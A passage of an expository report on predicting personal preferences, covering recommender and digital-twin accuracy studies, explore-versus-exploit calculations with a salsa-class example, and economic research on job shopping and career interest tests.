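*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to the test this section began with. Its data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a University of Minnesota lab. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Members rated 551 of these films at least a day later, and typically about two months later.

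Chen and colleagues compared the guesses with the site's own predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The last column shows how often each forecast put two films in the right order when the same member later rated them differently. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars out of 5) | Pairs in the right order |
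|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Best trained model, combining all the others | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Model using the member's ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

People clearly beat every machine on correlation and error. On ordering, they beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models could be chance.

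The trained models' predictions were at least as good as people's own guesses where the models had plenty of data. Members sometimes said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years earlier. These were mostly old, popular films, and the members were heavy users. For these films, the models' predictions correlated 0.70 to 0.73 with the old ratings, and the members' guesses correlated 0.67. In the main sample, people had the biggest advantage on films that few others had rated.

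Combining the two kinds of forecast improves accuracy. When Chen and colleagues added a member's guess to all the data available to the machines, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and the mean squared error fell by 26%. Guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question, so an assistant would have to ask about the particular option it is considering. It should also ask sparingly, since MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts.

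Guessing about a film differs a lot from guessing about a speed date, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of the speed-dating result. Someone guessing about a film often knows the director, the actors and what critics thought, so her guess already draws on some surrogate reports. A photo and a list of favourite foods reveal much less about a date. The person guessing about the film also has to predict only what she will think of it, which Levine and colleagues suggest people do well. The newcomer's guess about salsa probably falls in between, because she has danced at weddings but never taken a class.

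### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

No forecast can be perfect, because people often rate the same thing differently the second time. When MovieLens members rated a film again after a median of three years, they gave it the same number of stars 49% of the time, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86.

That correlation of 0.86 sets a rough upper limit on how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a rating is the person's lasting opinion plus random noise from her mood or the company that night. The correlation between two ratings of the same thing is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting opinion. A perfect forecast of her lasting opinion would correlate with a single rating at the square root of that share, which is about 0.93. Even the members' own guesses, at 0.69, were well below this limit.

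Recommender researchers call the error that remains at this limit the "magic barrier". *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) shows that as systems get close to it, their ranking depends on chance, and a different system might come first if the same people rated everything again. When a company claims that its assistant has a slightly lower error than a rival's, the difference may be only noise.

### Digital twins

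Language models can also make predictions from a description of the person. Researchers call a model a digital twin if it uses what a particular person has said before to answer as she would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes an earlier study in which twins built from interviews with over 1,000 people matched their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Measuring accuracy relative to people's own consistency is a fair way to allow for noise, but it doesn't show whether the personal information helped.

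Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) checked this directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which reports 19 new studies with people who had already answered over 500 questions about themselves. They gave those answers to a language model so it could respond as each person's "digital twin", then compared the twins' responses with the people's own on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a miss by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

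| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than random answers, which get 63%. The hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation, but it was still low.

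The two studies also measured correlation differently. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and measured how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers. The interview study took one person at a time and compared predicted and actual answers across questions, which gives much higher correlations. Suppose a model predicts that everyone will rate a free concert high, a salsa class in the middle and a tax seminar low. Its predictions will match most people's ratings well across the three events, even though it can't predict who would love salsa. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two measures separately for this reason.

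Later work found similar results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models predicted personality scores close to the population average, which kept the average error low but didn't capture how individuals differ. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Other researchers are trying to make better use of people's past survey answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts each person's answers into background, decision-making and values. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selects which answers to use for each prediction.

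Newer models may do better than those Peng and colleagues tested in 2025. But these studies compare a twin's answers with a person's questionnaire answers, so even a twin that matched them perfectly might only reproduce her own guess about salsa, including any mistakes.

### Predictions that seem right because nobody tests them

A prediction that keeps the newcomer away from salsa never gets tested, so the assistant's record can look perfect even if that prediction is wrong. For example, the assistant might predict that she will rate pottery 7 out of 10 and salsa 3, and then book only pottery all year. If she gives pottery a 7, every rating on record matches its prediction.

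Several things can inflate a predictor's score in this way. People may grow to like what they keep getting. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own rating towards it. People also mostly try what they expect to like. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars and only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one, so the data provide little evidence about films that people expected to hate. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, and people still predicted more accurately than the machines. The correction works only if the recorded data capture why people skipped a film.

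An assistant that counts attendance as enjoyment also faces what Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) call the inversion problem, because it has to infer someone's state of mind from data that show only behaviour. The newcomer may keep going to pottery because she has paid for the term or doesn't want to let a friend down. An assistant could predict her attendance perfectly and still be wrong about whether she enjoys it.

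In a fairer test, she would rate each evening before seeing the assistant's prediction, and she would try a few classes picked at random, including some the assistant expects her to dislike. She would have a few bad evenings as a result. Even then, if salsa takes her three months to enjoy, a single evening of it would make the assistant's prediction of 3 look right.

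## Working out what trying things costs and what it is worth

Whether it is worth risking a bad evening at a new class depends largely on how many more evenings there will be. Suppose the newcomer now goes to pottery every week and gets 6 points of enjoyment from each class. A salsa class on the same night would give her 8 points a week if she likes it and 3 if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 40% chance she will like it, and one evening would be enough to find out.

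On average, the trial evening is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 points, which is 1 point less than pottery. If she dislikes salsa, she goes back to pottery and loses nothing more. If she likes it, she gains 2 points a week for the N weeks that are left. Her expected gain from trying salsa is therefore:

0.8N − 1

This is positive if at least two weeks are left after the trial, even though she will probably dislike salsa. She loses 3 points only once if the evening is bad, but gains 2 extra points every week if it is good.

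### Adding a prediction

Now suppose an assistant predicts whether she will like salsa. It is right about 80% of the people who would like it and 80% of the people who wouldn't, and she tries salsa only if the prediction is favourable. This is how things would turn out for 100 people in her position:

| | Would like salsa | Wouldn't like salsa |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable prediction, so they try it | 32 | 12 |
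| Unfavourable prediction, so they stay at pottery | 8 | 48 |

On the trial evening, 32 people gain 2 points and 12 lose 3, which averages 0.28 points per person across all 100. After that, the 32 gain 2 points a week, which averages 0.64. With the assistant as a filter, the expected gain per person from the trial and the N weeks after it is therefore 0.64N + 0.28.

| Weeks left after the trial | Gain if everyone tries salsa | Gain if the assistant filters |
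|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 39.0 | 32.3 |

The filter does better if fewer than eight weeks are left, because it spares most people a bad evening. If more weeks are left, people do better by trying salsa for themselves, because the filter keeps 8 of the 100 people from ever learning that they would like it. These people, shown in the bottom left of the first table, miss out on 2 points every week. They are a fifth of those who would like salsa.

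The newcomer can also work this out after seeing an unfavourable prediction. Of the 56 people who get one, 8 would like salsa, so her chance falls from 40% to about 14%. A trial is still worthwhile if she has more than eight weeks left. In that case, she should try salsa whatever the assistant predicts, and the prediction is useful only for deciding what to try first.

A more accurate assistant is worth following for longer:

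| Accuracy of the prediction | Own trials do better after about | People per 100 who never learn that they like salsa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 weeks | 16 |
| 70% | 4 weeks | 12 |
| 80% | 8 weeks | 8 |
| 90% | 19 weeks | 4 |
| 95% | 42 weeks | 2 |

An accuracy of 80% is a generous assumption for predictions of taste. The algorithms in the previous section that picked which of two films or jokes a person would prefer had accuracies mostly between 55% and 70%, although that is a slightly different task.

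Predictions are worth more when a trial takes longer. Suppose everyone gets only 3 points a week from salsa for the first four weeks, and then finds out whether they like it. The trial then means giving up 12 points, so trying salsa without a prediction is worthwhile only if more than 15 weeks are left afterwards. A filter with 80% accuracy would be better than universal trials when up to 42 weeks are left. But the assistant would have to predict how someone's taste will develop over a month, which is presumably harder.

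### Why an unfamiliar option deserves a bonus

Salsa averages 5 points and pottery 6, yet with a few weeks to go, salsa is the better choice for next week. The score pottery would need to make a trial of salsa not worthwhile rises with the number of weeks left after the trial. It is 5 points, salsa's average, with no weeks left, 5.9 with one, 6.8 with four, 7.4 with ten and 7.9 with fifty.

Anything above 5 is a bonus for what she might learn. She can drop salsa if she dislikes it and keep going if she likes it, so the uncertainty helps her more than it hurts her. The bonus shrinks as the term goes on because she has fewer weeks left to use what she learns, so it might make sense for her to try salsa in September but not in the last week of term.

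The Gittins index, which the best unassisted learner in Chan's simulations used, applies this idea to many uncertain options at once. An option's index is the guaranteed reward per round that would leave a person indifferent between taking that reward from the start and trying the option for as long as she likes before switching to the reward. She works out the index for each option and always picks the option with the highest. In the standard version of the problem, where each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, no other rule does better on average. With a fixed end date, the rule is still right for choosing between one familiar option and one new one, but not always for choosing among several new ones.

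The bonus also shrinks as evidence builds up. *Gittens Index* [sic] (2019), an online explainer, lists values from the 1979 paper in which Gittins introduced the index. They are for a slot machine that either pays out or doesn't, when each pull counts three quarters as much as the one before. The index is 0.62 after one win and one loss, 0.58 after two of each, and 0.56 after three of each. The average payout is 0.5 in all three cases, but the index falls because there is less left to learn about the machine.

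### Do people try too little?

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to see what these commuters did afterwards. One commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, started from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two stations for a while and then settled on the new one.

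Larcom and colleagues studied 18,113 regular commuters, 6,946 of whom had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Among these 6,946, the share making a different journey a week after the strike ended was 5.4 percentage points higher for those who had changed their journey during the strike than for those who hadn't.

Some of that difference may exist because some people change routes more easily than others. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared people whose usual station had closed with everyone else, the difference was 2.6 points. They think this figure is too low because the comparison treats people as unaffected if the strike closed only the station where they changed trains.

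After the strike, commuters who had changed their journey during it saved an average of about 20 seconds each way, on a journey of about 32 minutes. That average includes the large majority who went back to their old route. Larcom and colleagues value the saving at about £380 per person over four years. They then apply an optimal search rule that Gittins and the economist Martin Weitzman discovered independently. Under this rule, commuters who hadn't experimented before the strike were behaving sensibly only if trying the most promising new route for one day would have cost them more than £380. Larcom and colleagues find that implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. In the published version, they claim more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

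The £380 calculation assumes that commuters had a realistic idea of what they could gain. They may not have, since the Underground map distorts distances, and the strike had larger effects where the map is more distorted. A commuter who wrongly believes she already has the best route sees no reason to look for another.

About 19 in 20 of the commuters who had to experiment found no better route, and their journeys took about 4.5 minutes longer each way for two days. Larcom and colleagues estimate that the time saved by the others will still outweigh these delays, because a better route saves time every working day for years. The salsa calculation works the same way, with a small loss for most people and a lasting gain for a few.

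People may be too cautious about bigger decisions as well. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, and analysed 22,511 tosses. For important decisions, such as whether to end a relationship or quit a job (which is also a way of trying another), people were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change if the coin came up in favour of it.

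Six months later, these people were also happier than those whose coin had come up for leaving things as they were, by roughly a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. Levitt attributes all of this difference to the one person in nine who made the change because of the coin, which implies that the change made those people about 2.2 points happier. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. Levitt found no clear effect on happiness after two months, or for minor decisions such as whether to dye one's hair.

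If people judged these decisions well, those who were truly undecided should have been about equally happy whether or not they made a change. The results suggest that they were too reluctant to make one.

But the participants selected themselves. Most were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also undecided enough to let a coin influence whether they left a job or a partner. The random toss allows a fair comparison within this group, but the result may not apply to anyone else, least of all to someone content with her situation. Many participants also never completed the six-month survey, and those who had followed the coin were more likely to respond. Levitt found no sign that this distorted the effect on happiness, but he called the results "merely suggestive" in the 2016 working paper.

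Both studies were also more likely to detect too little exploration than too much, because the strike study selected commuters with a fixed routine and the coin study attracted people who were hesitating over a change. Neither would detect that someone who switches evening classes every fortnight and never gets past beginner level is exploring too much. The heavy explorers in the music experiment did try too much. Settled people with plenty of time left may well try too little, but this doesn't mean an assistant should push everyone to try more.

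### When the first try goes badly

Mark Twain wrote about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A bad first night, like the pessimistic guesses about made-up fruits in the shopping experiment, keeps a person away, so she never corrects her mistake. The effect is strongest for new options and for those that vary a lot. If salsa nights range from wonderful to dreadful while pottery is always pleasant, she is more likely to have a dreadful first night at salsa, even if the two are equally good on average.

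The effect occurs even if she only cuts back after a bad start. Suppose evenings at a class average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, and she starts by going twice. If those two evenings average more than 6, she goes ten more times, and otherwise she goes once more. A formula in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) implies that people who do this will rate the class at about 5.7 on average, and about 59% of them will underrate it. This happens because ten more evenings mostly cancel out a lucky start, but one more does little to correct an unlucky one.

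Denrell shows that perfect statistical reasoning only partly solves the problem. Ideal learners are right on average, but more than half of them still end up too pessimistic. Online reviews can have a similar bias, because people avoid products with bad reviews and so never write the better reviews that would correct them. This makes average ratings, which the previous section recommended for users an assistant hardly knows, less reliable.

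Giving things a second chance reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes people stick with truly bad options for longer. Showing people what they missed seems to help only partly. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time when the change in the options was an improvement and 67% when it was a decline. People who saw the results of both options picked the better one 52% and 64% of the time. An assistant can't show the newcomer what she missed, because nobody knows how much she would have enjoyed the salsa night she skipped.

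False first impressions may also last longer when people are trying to avoid something bad. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), people drew balls from two identical bags after an uneven set of early draws had suggested that one bag was better. The researchers found no lasting bias when the balls could win people money, but they found signs that the false impression persisted when the balls could lose them money. If the same is true of evening classes, someone who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment may hold on to a wrong first impression longer than someone who mainly wants to have fun.

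### What the calculation leaves out

The salsa calculation counts only how much she enjoys each class. A trial also takes time and money, and it may be embarrassing. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing c points of enjoyment per trial. Everyone who tries salsa loses those points, but only 44 people in 100 try it when the assistant acts as a filter. This moves the point where trying salsa herself becomes better than using the filter from 8 weeks to 8 + 3.5c weeks. If the fee, the shoes and the late bus home bother her as much as losing 2 points of enjoyment, the filter is better for up to 15 weeks. The value of c differs a lot between people, and an assistant may know the price of the class without knowing how much she dreads dancing in front of strangers.

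Possible harm is harder to include in an average. If she counts a ruined knee as a loss of 500 points, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it lowers the average by only half a point, but she may feel that no number of good evenings would make up for it. Averages are a poor guide to choices that cannot be undone, which a later section covers.

Trying things can also be pleasant in itself. During the Underground strike, a commuter named Andy took a river boat to work and told the BBC it was "a great journey". If the novelty of a salsa night is worth 2 points to the newcomer whether or not she likes salsa, then c is −2, and her own trials do better than the filter after only one week.

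She may learn something from a class she dislikes, too. After a bad night of salsa, she could realize that she hates dancing with strangers but loves the music, and she might then look for a percussion class she would never have thought of otherwise. The calculation counts that night only as a loss of 3 points.

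## How much young workers gain by trying different jobs

A job takes up far more of a person's week than an evening class, and someone starting out can expect to work for about forty years. Trying several jobs early in a career to find one that fits, which economists call job shopping, could therefore benefit a worker for a long time. Job shopping is also easier to study than trying classes, because governments record people's employers and pay. Those records don't show whether people liked the work, so most of the evidence is about pay.

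### Why the young should try the riskier job first

Suppose the newcomer is 22 and has two job offers. An office job pays £30,000 a year. A sales job pays £40,000 to people who are good at it and £20,000 to people who aren't. She thinks she is equally likely to be good or bad at it, and she will find out within a year.

Both jobs pay £30,000 on average in the first year. But if she starts in sales, she can find out whether she is good at it and move to the office if she isn't. From the second year on she will earn £35,000 on average, so she gains £5,000 a year until she retires. This is the same calculation as in the salsa example, with years in place of weeks. Someone who had only one year left to work, or who couldn't leave sales, would gain nothing by starting there.

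The economist William Johnson studied a more realistic case in *A Theory of Job Shopping* (1978), and Heckman works through it in *Notes on "A Theory of Job Shopping"* (2023). Two jobs pay the same on average, but pay varies between workers in both. Part of the variation comes from a general ability that helps in either job, and part is specific to each job. A worker tries one job for a period and can then switch for free. She does best if she starts in the job where pay varies more and leaves if she earns less than the average there.

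Compared with spending both periods in one job, her expected gain is:

(σ − ρσ′) / √(2π)

Here σ is the standard deviation of pay in the job she tries first, σ′ is the standard deviation in the other job, and ρ is the correlation between how well people do in the two. The formula applies as long as the result is positive. If the standard deviation is £10,000 in sales and £5,000 in the office, she gains this much over two years:

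| She starts in | Success in the two jobs is unrelated (ρ = 0) | People good at one tend to be good at the other (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £4,000 | £3,400 |
| The office | £2,000 | £800 |

The correlation lowers the gain, though sales is still the better place to start. Someone who does badly in sales will probably do worse than average in the office too, so her fallback is less attractive.

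Heckman stresses that the variation has to be in people's actual earnings, not in errors in measuring them. It also has to last from one year to the next. If sales commissions swing at random for everyone, she can't use a good first year to predict the second, and the riskier job loses its advantage. In the model, she also cares only about her average income. If she has rent to pay and no savings, a year on £20,000 may be a good reason to take the office job.

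### Learning how good a match is

In the same period, Boyan Jovanovic modelled how a worker and an employer find out whether they suit each other. Taber (2015), in *Matching*, sets out a simple version of the 1979 model. Each pairing of a worker and an employer has a quality that neither of them knows at first. What she produces in a year depends on that quality plus luck, and the employer pays her what it expects her to produce. After the first year, the best estimate of the match is:

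m = (1 − K)μ + Ky

Here μ is the average output in new jobs, y is what she produced, and K is the share of the variation in output that comes from the match rather than luck. Suppose new jobs average £30,000 and K is one half. If she produces £22,000 in her first year, the estimate is £26,000, because half of the shortfall was probably bad luck.

She stays if the estimate is above a cutoff. The cutoff is lowest at the start, when the job could still turn out much better than it looks, and it rises as she learns more. An estimate of £26,000 might be good enough after one year but not after five. Average pay rises with time in a job even if nobody gets better at the work, because people in bad matches leave.

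Robert Miller's *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) applies the bandit problem to whole occupations. A young worker should pick the occupation with the highest Gittins index, which favours occupations where she can find out quickly whether they suit her. Heckman points out that Miller and Jovanovic both leave out the general ability in Johnson's model. Leaving it out makes the problem easier to solve, but it means that in their models she learns nothing about other jobs from failing at sales. In reality, she might learn that she dislikes persuading strangers, which would count against fundraising too.

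How much a young worker gains by trying different jobs also depends on whether she is looking for the right career or the right employer. In a 1999 model by Derek Neal, which Taber describes, pay depends on both. A worker can change employers without changing careers, but a new career means a new employer. She therefore does best to settle on a career first, because finding the best sales firm does her little good if she then leaves sales.

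Young American men roughly followed this pattern. When high school graduates left their first employer in a career, 69% of the moves were to a different occupation and industry, compared with only 22% when they had already changed employers once within that career.

### Seven employers in ten years

In 1919, the economist Sumner Slichter called the "try and try again" way of getting a better job plainly wasteful. Topel and Ward (1988), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, quote Slichter and disagree. They followed 9,919 white men from the age of 18, using US Social Security records from 1957 to 1972 that show what each employer paid a worker every three months. The men averaged seven full-time jobs in their first ten years of work. Two thirds of new jobs ended within a year, and only about one man in 20 stayed in one job for the whole decade.

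Topel and Ward compared the pay of 872 men with long records before and after each job move, and subtracted the raise each man could have expected if he had stayed. The average gain was about 10%. It was roughly 15% for moves in the first two and a half years and 5% for moves after seven and a half years. Over the decade, the men's pay rose to more than two and a half times its starting level, and the gains from moving made up about a third of that growth.

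Men presumably changed jobs when they had a good offer. Those who stayed may not have had one, so they wouldn't necessarily have gained 10% by leaving.

### How much of the gain is discovery?

Someone who already knew what she liked and how every job would suit her would still change jobs whenever a better offer came along. Economists call this climbing the job ladder. She would earn more with each move without learning anything about herself. Topel and Ward explain the men's moves with a model of this kind, in which outside offers arrive at random. They also found that later jobs tended to last longer than earlier ones. The job ladder can explain this, because someone with a good job rarely gets a better offer, but pure trial and error can't, because each new job would be as uncertain as the last.

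Some moves have more to do with bad luck. *Wage Risk and the Value of Job Mobility in Early Employment Careers* estimates that young workers gain a lot from being able to leave an employer when their pay there worsens. Others lose their jobs. Topel and Ward's Social Security records don't show why jobs ended, but half of the first jobs that ended within a year were followed by a period with little or no recorded work.

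The people who move a lot may also differ from those who don't. *Job Change Patterns and the Wages of Young Men* (Light and McGarry, 1998) followed 2,292 white American men for eight years after they left school. The men left an average of 4.9 jobs, and about two thirds of the departures with a known reason were voluntary. By the end, men who had never left a job earned an average of $10.72 an hour, and men who had left ten or more earned $7.09.

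Frequent movers still earned less when Light and McGarry allowed for lasting differences between workers and between jobs, although the gap was much smaller. So a tendency for less productive workers to move more doesn't fully explain the gap. A job ladder doesn't explain it either if people know how good each job is before they take it. The pattern fits better with people taking jobs that turn out worse than they expected, leaving, and sometimes being unlucky again. Light and McGarry acknowledge that other explanations would also fit, such as some people gaining more than others from staying in a job.

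To separate the causes, economists build structural models, in which they write each possible cause as an equation and estimate how strong it must be to produce the observed pattern. Éva Nagypál (2007), whose model Taber also describes, separates learning how well a worker suits a job from getting better at the job through practice. Both make workers less likely to leave over time, but their effects differ when the price of a firm's product falls. Practice gives the firm a reason to keep its experienced workers. If learning about the match matters more, the firm may let go of long-serving workers it knows to be mediocre and keep newer ones who could still turn out well.

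Nagypál fitted the model to French surveys of workers and employers. After a short time, more practice seemed to make little difference, although that estimate was imprecise. Finding out how good a match was took a long time. This supports the idea that people learn about a match by staying in the job, and suggests that a week's trial reveals little, at least about how productive someone will be.

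### Shopping around or staying put

Gardecki and Neumark (1997), in *Order from Chaos?*, found that how well Americans were doing at work by their late twenties to mid-thirties was mostly unrelated to their first years in the labour market. If moving around helps so much, people who settle early should earn less later on, but the study found no such pattern.

This comparison is hard to interpret because people who find a good job early have a reason to stay. Neumark, in *Youth Labor Markets in the U.S.*, therefore looked for a reason to stay that was unrelated to how good the job was. Young people who left school when unemployment was high stayed in their jobs longer, presumably because they had fewer other jobs to go to. Neumark used these differences in unemployment to estimate how staying affected their pay in 1992, about ten years later.

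Each extra year that young workers spent in their longest job during their first five years of work raised men's later pay by 7% to 13% and women's by 12% to 24%, depending on the method. A simple comparison had given only 1% for men and 2% for women. Neumark argues that people who gain a lot from changing jobs do it more often and end up well paid, so the simple comparison hides the benefit that others get from staying.

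These estimates are large, and Neumark suspects that they are somewhat too high. They are valid only if early unemployment affected later pay solely through how long people stayed in a job, but employers may choose more carefully in a slump and so make better matches. For men, the effect fell to 5% and was no longer statistically significant once Neumark allowed for how long they had been in their current job. The results for the number of jobs people had held were less consistent, and those for women were unreliable.

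Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Topel and Ward. Yankow, in *The Effect of Cumulative Job Mobility on Early-Career Wage Development*, used data up to 2017 on 6,674 younger Americans and predicted wages for three types of worker. The stayer never changes jobs. The matcher and the mover both leave five jobs in ten years, but the matcher moves mostly at the start, while the mover keeps going at a steady rate. Their predicted wages compare with the stayer's like this:

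| | At the start | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male matcher | −7% | 0% | +3% |
| Male mover | −7% | −16% | −18% |
| Female matcher | −10% | −5% | +2% |
| Female mover | −10% | −19% | −19% |

After the first two years, changing jobs raised pay only if it led to a job the person kept for longer. *Job Shopping Among Young Men* (Johnson, 1980) found something similar in an earlier generation. Job changes in the first five years of work improved the match between workers and jobs, but changes in the next five reduced wages.

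Matchers end the ten years on a higher wage than stayers, but their predicted wages over the whole period add up to less, by about 1% for men and 5% for women. They come out ahead only if their lead lasts. Stayers also start on the highest wage, though, probably because people who are lucky with their first job have no reason to leave it. Someone with a poor first job therefore couldn't expect to earn as much as these stayers by staying in it.

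Frequent moves may also lower wages. In *Does Job Hopping Help or Hinder Careers?*, Fan and De Varo found that job hopping was associated with lower wages for college graduates, but not for high school graduates. The association was strongest for college graduates who had stayed in jobs for less than a year. Fan and De Varo suggest that employers treat a string of short jobs as a sign of low ability. If so, trying a sales job to see whether it suits her could lower the newcomer's wages long after she has learned from it.

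### Trying subjects before choosing one

Students can try out subjects before they look for a job. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compared graduates from England, where students applied for one subject while still at school, with graduates from Scotland, where students usually took several subjects for two years before choosing.

A student who specializes early gains more skill in one subject, so she gives up more by taking an unrelated job. If university mattered mainly for those skills, English graduates, who specialized earlier, should have been less likely than Scottish ones to switch to unrelated work. They should have been more likely to switch if university mattered more for helping students find out what suited them, because more of them would have picked the wrong subject.

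English graduates did switch more. Among people who graduated in 1980, Scottish graduates were about 6 percentage points less likely to take an unrelated job in their first year, and about 42% of them did so. This estimate is based on where students lived before university, because undecided English students might have gone to Scotland for the extra choice.

Malamud found no such difference between England and Wales, where students in both countries specialized early, or between people with English and Scottish graduate degrees, which both required an early choice. While at university, 18% of Scottish students changed their main subject, compared with 7% in England, so Scottish students were not simply less inclined to switch.

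The effect on pay is less impressive. In *Breadth vs. Depth* (2010), Malamud found that graduates who switched to unrelated work earned about 7% less at first, but the gap had disappeared after six years. Average pay and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two countries. Learning less about the chosen subject may have roughly cancelled out the benefit of choosing better, or the benefit may not have been financial. Graduates who switched were less likely to think their degree had helped them get an interesting job.

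### What advice could replace

Malamud's model also implies that students need less time to sample subjects if they already have a good idea of what suits them. An assistant could give young workers some of that knowledge, because a person can check pay, hours and typical duties before taking a job. The newcomer's assistant could find out what new salespeople really earn, how many leave within a year and how much of the day they spend on the phone. If she can't work Saturdays, checking the hours first could save her from spending a month in a job she can't keep.

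An assistant could also look for better-paid openings in the kind of work a young worker already does. Some of the gain that Topel and Ward measured probably came from finding such openings, and she could get that part of the gain without trying a string of jobs.

An assistant would find it much harder to tell her how she will feel after forty people have hung up on her, or whether she and her manager will get on. Even a fairly accurate prediction leaves much of this uncertainty. If predicted and actual success in sales have a correlation of r, and σ is the original standard deviation, the standard deviation that remains is σ√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 leaves 87% of the original spread and 0.8 leaves 60%, so she would still learn a lot by trying the job.

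The assistant might do more good by making the trial safer. Johnson's argument depends on the young worker being able to leave the sales job, and the office job may be gone by the time she wants it. The assistant could ask whether the office would hold the offer open, or look for a sales job with a short notice period. It could also arrange a day with a salesperson before she accepts, although one day would show her more about the work than about how good she could become at it.

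## How well interest tests and algorithms predict a fitting career

For about a century, career advisers have used questionnaires to point people towards suitable work. The usual kind is an interest inventory, in which people rate how much they like various activities and a scoring system turns their answers into a list of occupations. The US Department of Labor's career website, which offers a free one, gets more than a million visits a month, according to Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*. If such tests predict well, a young worker could get some of the gains from changing jobs without changing so often.

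### From answers to occupations

Most well-known interest tests sort interests into six types, which the psychologist John Holland developed from 1959 onwards. Suppose the newcomer takes one of these tests and gets the scores below, out of 40. The example activities come from *A preliminary analysis of the psychometric properties*, a study of a German version of the US government's test.

| Type | Example activities | Her score |
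|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Woodworking, mechanics | 11 |
| Investigative | Scientific research | 17 |
| Artistic | Painting, dancing | 26 |
| Social | Nursing, teaching | 31 |
| Enterprising | Selling, managing | 22 |
| Conventional | Accounting, tracking shipping records | 9 |

Her highest score is Social, and her top three types give her the code SAE. She gets a list of occupations with similar codes, such as primary school teaching. She can also use her scores to compare the two job offers from the previous section. Sales is mainly Enterprising, her third-highest type, and office work is mainly Conventional, her lowest. Of the three jobs, teaching therefore fits her interests best, followed by sales and then office work.

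Other inventories compare a test-taker's answers with those of people already in each occupation. In a hypothetical example from *How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?* (Hanna, 2018), accountants report more often than other people that they enjoy playing an instrument. A test-taker who also enjoys it would then score higher for accountancy, although playing an instrument has nothing to do with the work.

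If an interest test matches a student with teaching, that could mean she will probably become a teacher, that she would be good at it, or that she would enjoy it. Researchers have studied all three, and the results differ a lot.

### Do people enter the career a test points to?

The hit rate is the share of people whose later field or occupation matches what a test indicated. Hanna combined 130 studies published between 1939 and 2014, covering 309,033 people, and found an overall hit rate of 50.3%.

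Many of those studies didn't predict anything, because they tested people who were already in the occupation or degree course. Their hit rate was 54.6%, compared with 40.3% in studies that tested people first and checked what they were doing an average of about six years later. One very large study of students heading for college strongly affects both figures. Without it, they are 52.9% and 46.4%.

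The hit rate also depends on what researchers count as a hit. It was 71% when people only had to score higher than a comparison group on their own occupation's scale, and 41% when that scale had to be their highest.

Tests that assign people to one of Holland's six types were right 44% of the time. Researchers often compare such results with a chance level of one in six, or about 17%, but jobs are not spread evenly across the types. Guessing "Realistic" for every US worker in 2014 would have been right 30% of the time, so the tests' advantage over guessing is smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

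Hanna also reports hit rates for people working in each type of job:

| Type of job | Share of US workers | Workers whose test matched their type of job |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 30.3% | 53.9% |
| Investigative | 5.5% | 57.2% |
| Artistic | 1.7% | 40.4% |
| Social | 17.9% | 52.6% |
| Enterprising | 21.9% | 45.1% |
| Conventional | 22.7% | 48.1% |

These rates measure how many people in a type of job get the matching test result, but someone who has just taken a test needs to know how many people with their result work in the matching type of job. If 17 of 1,000 workers have artistic jobs, a 40% hit rate means that about 7 of them get an Artistic result. If 10% of the other 983 workers get one too, that adds 98 people, so only 7 of the 105 people with an Artistic result work in artistic jobs. The other 98 might well have enjoyed artistic work, but there are few such jobs.

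### Are they better at it, and do they enjoy it more?

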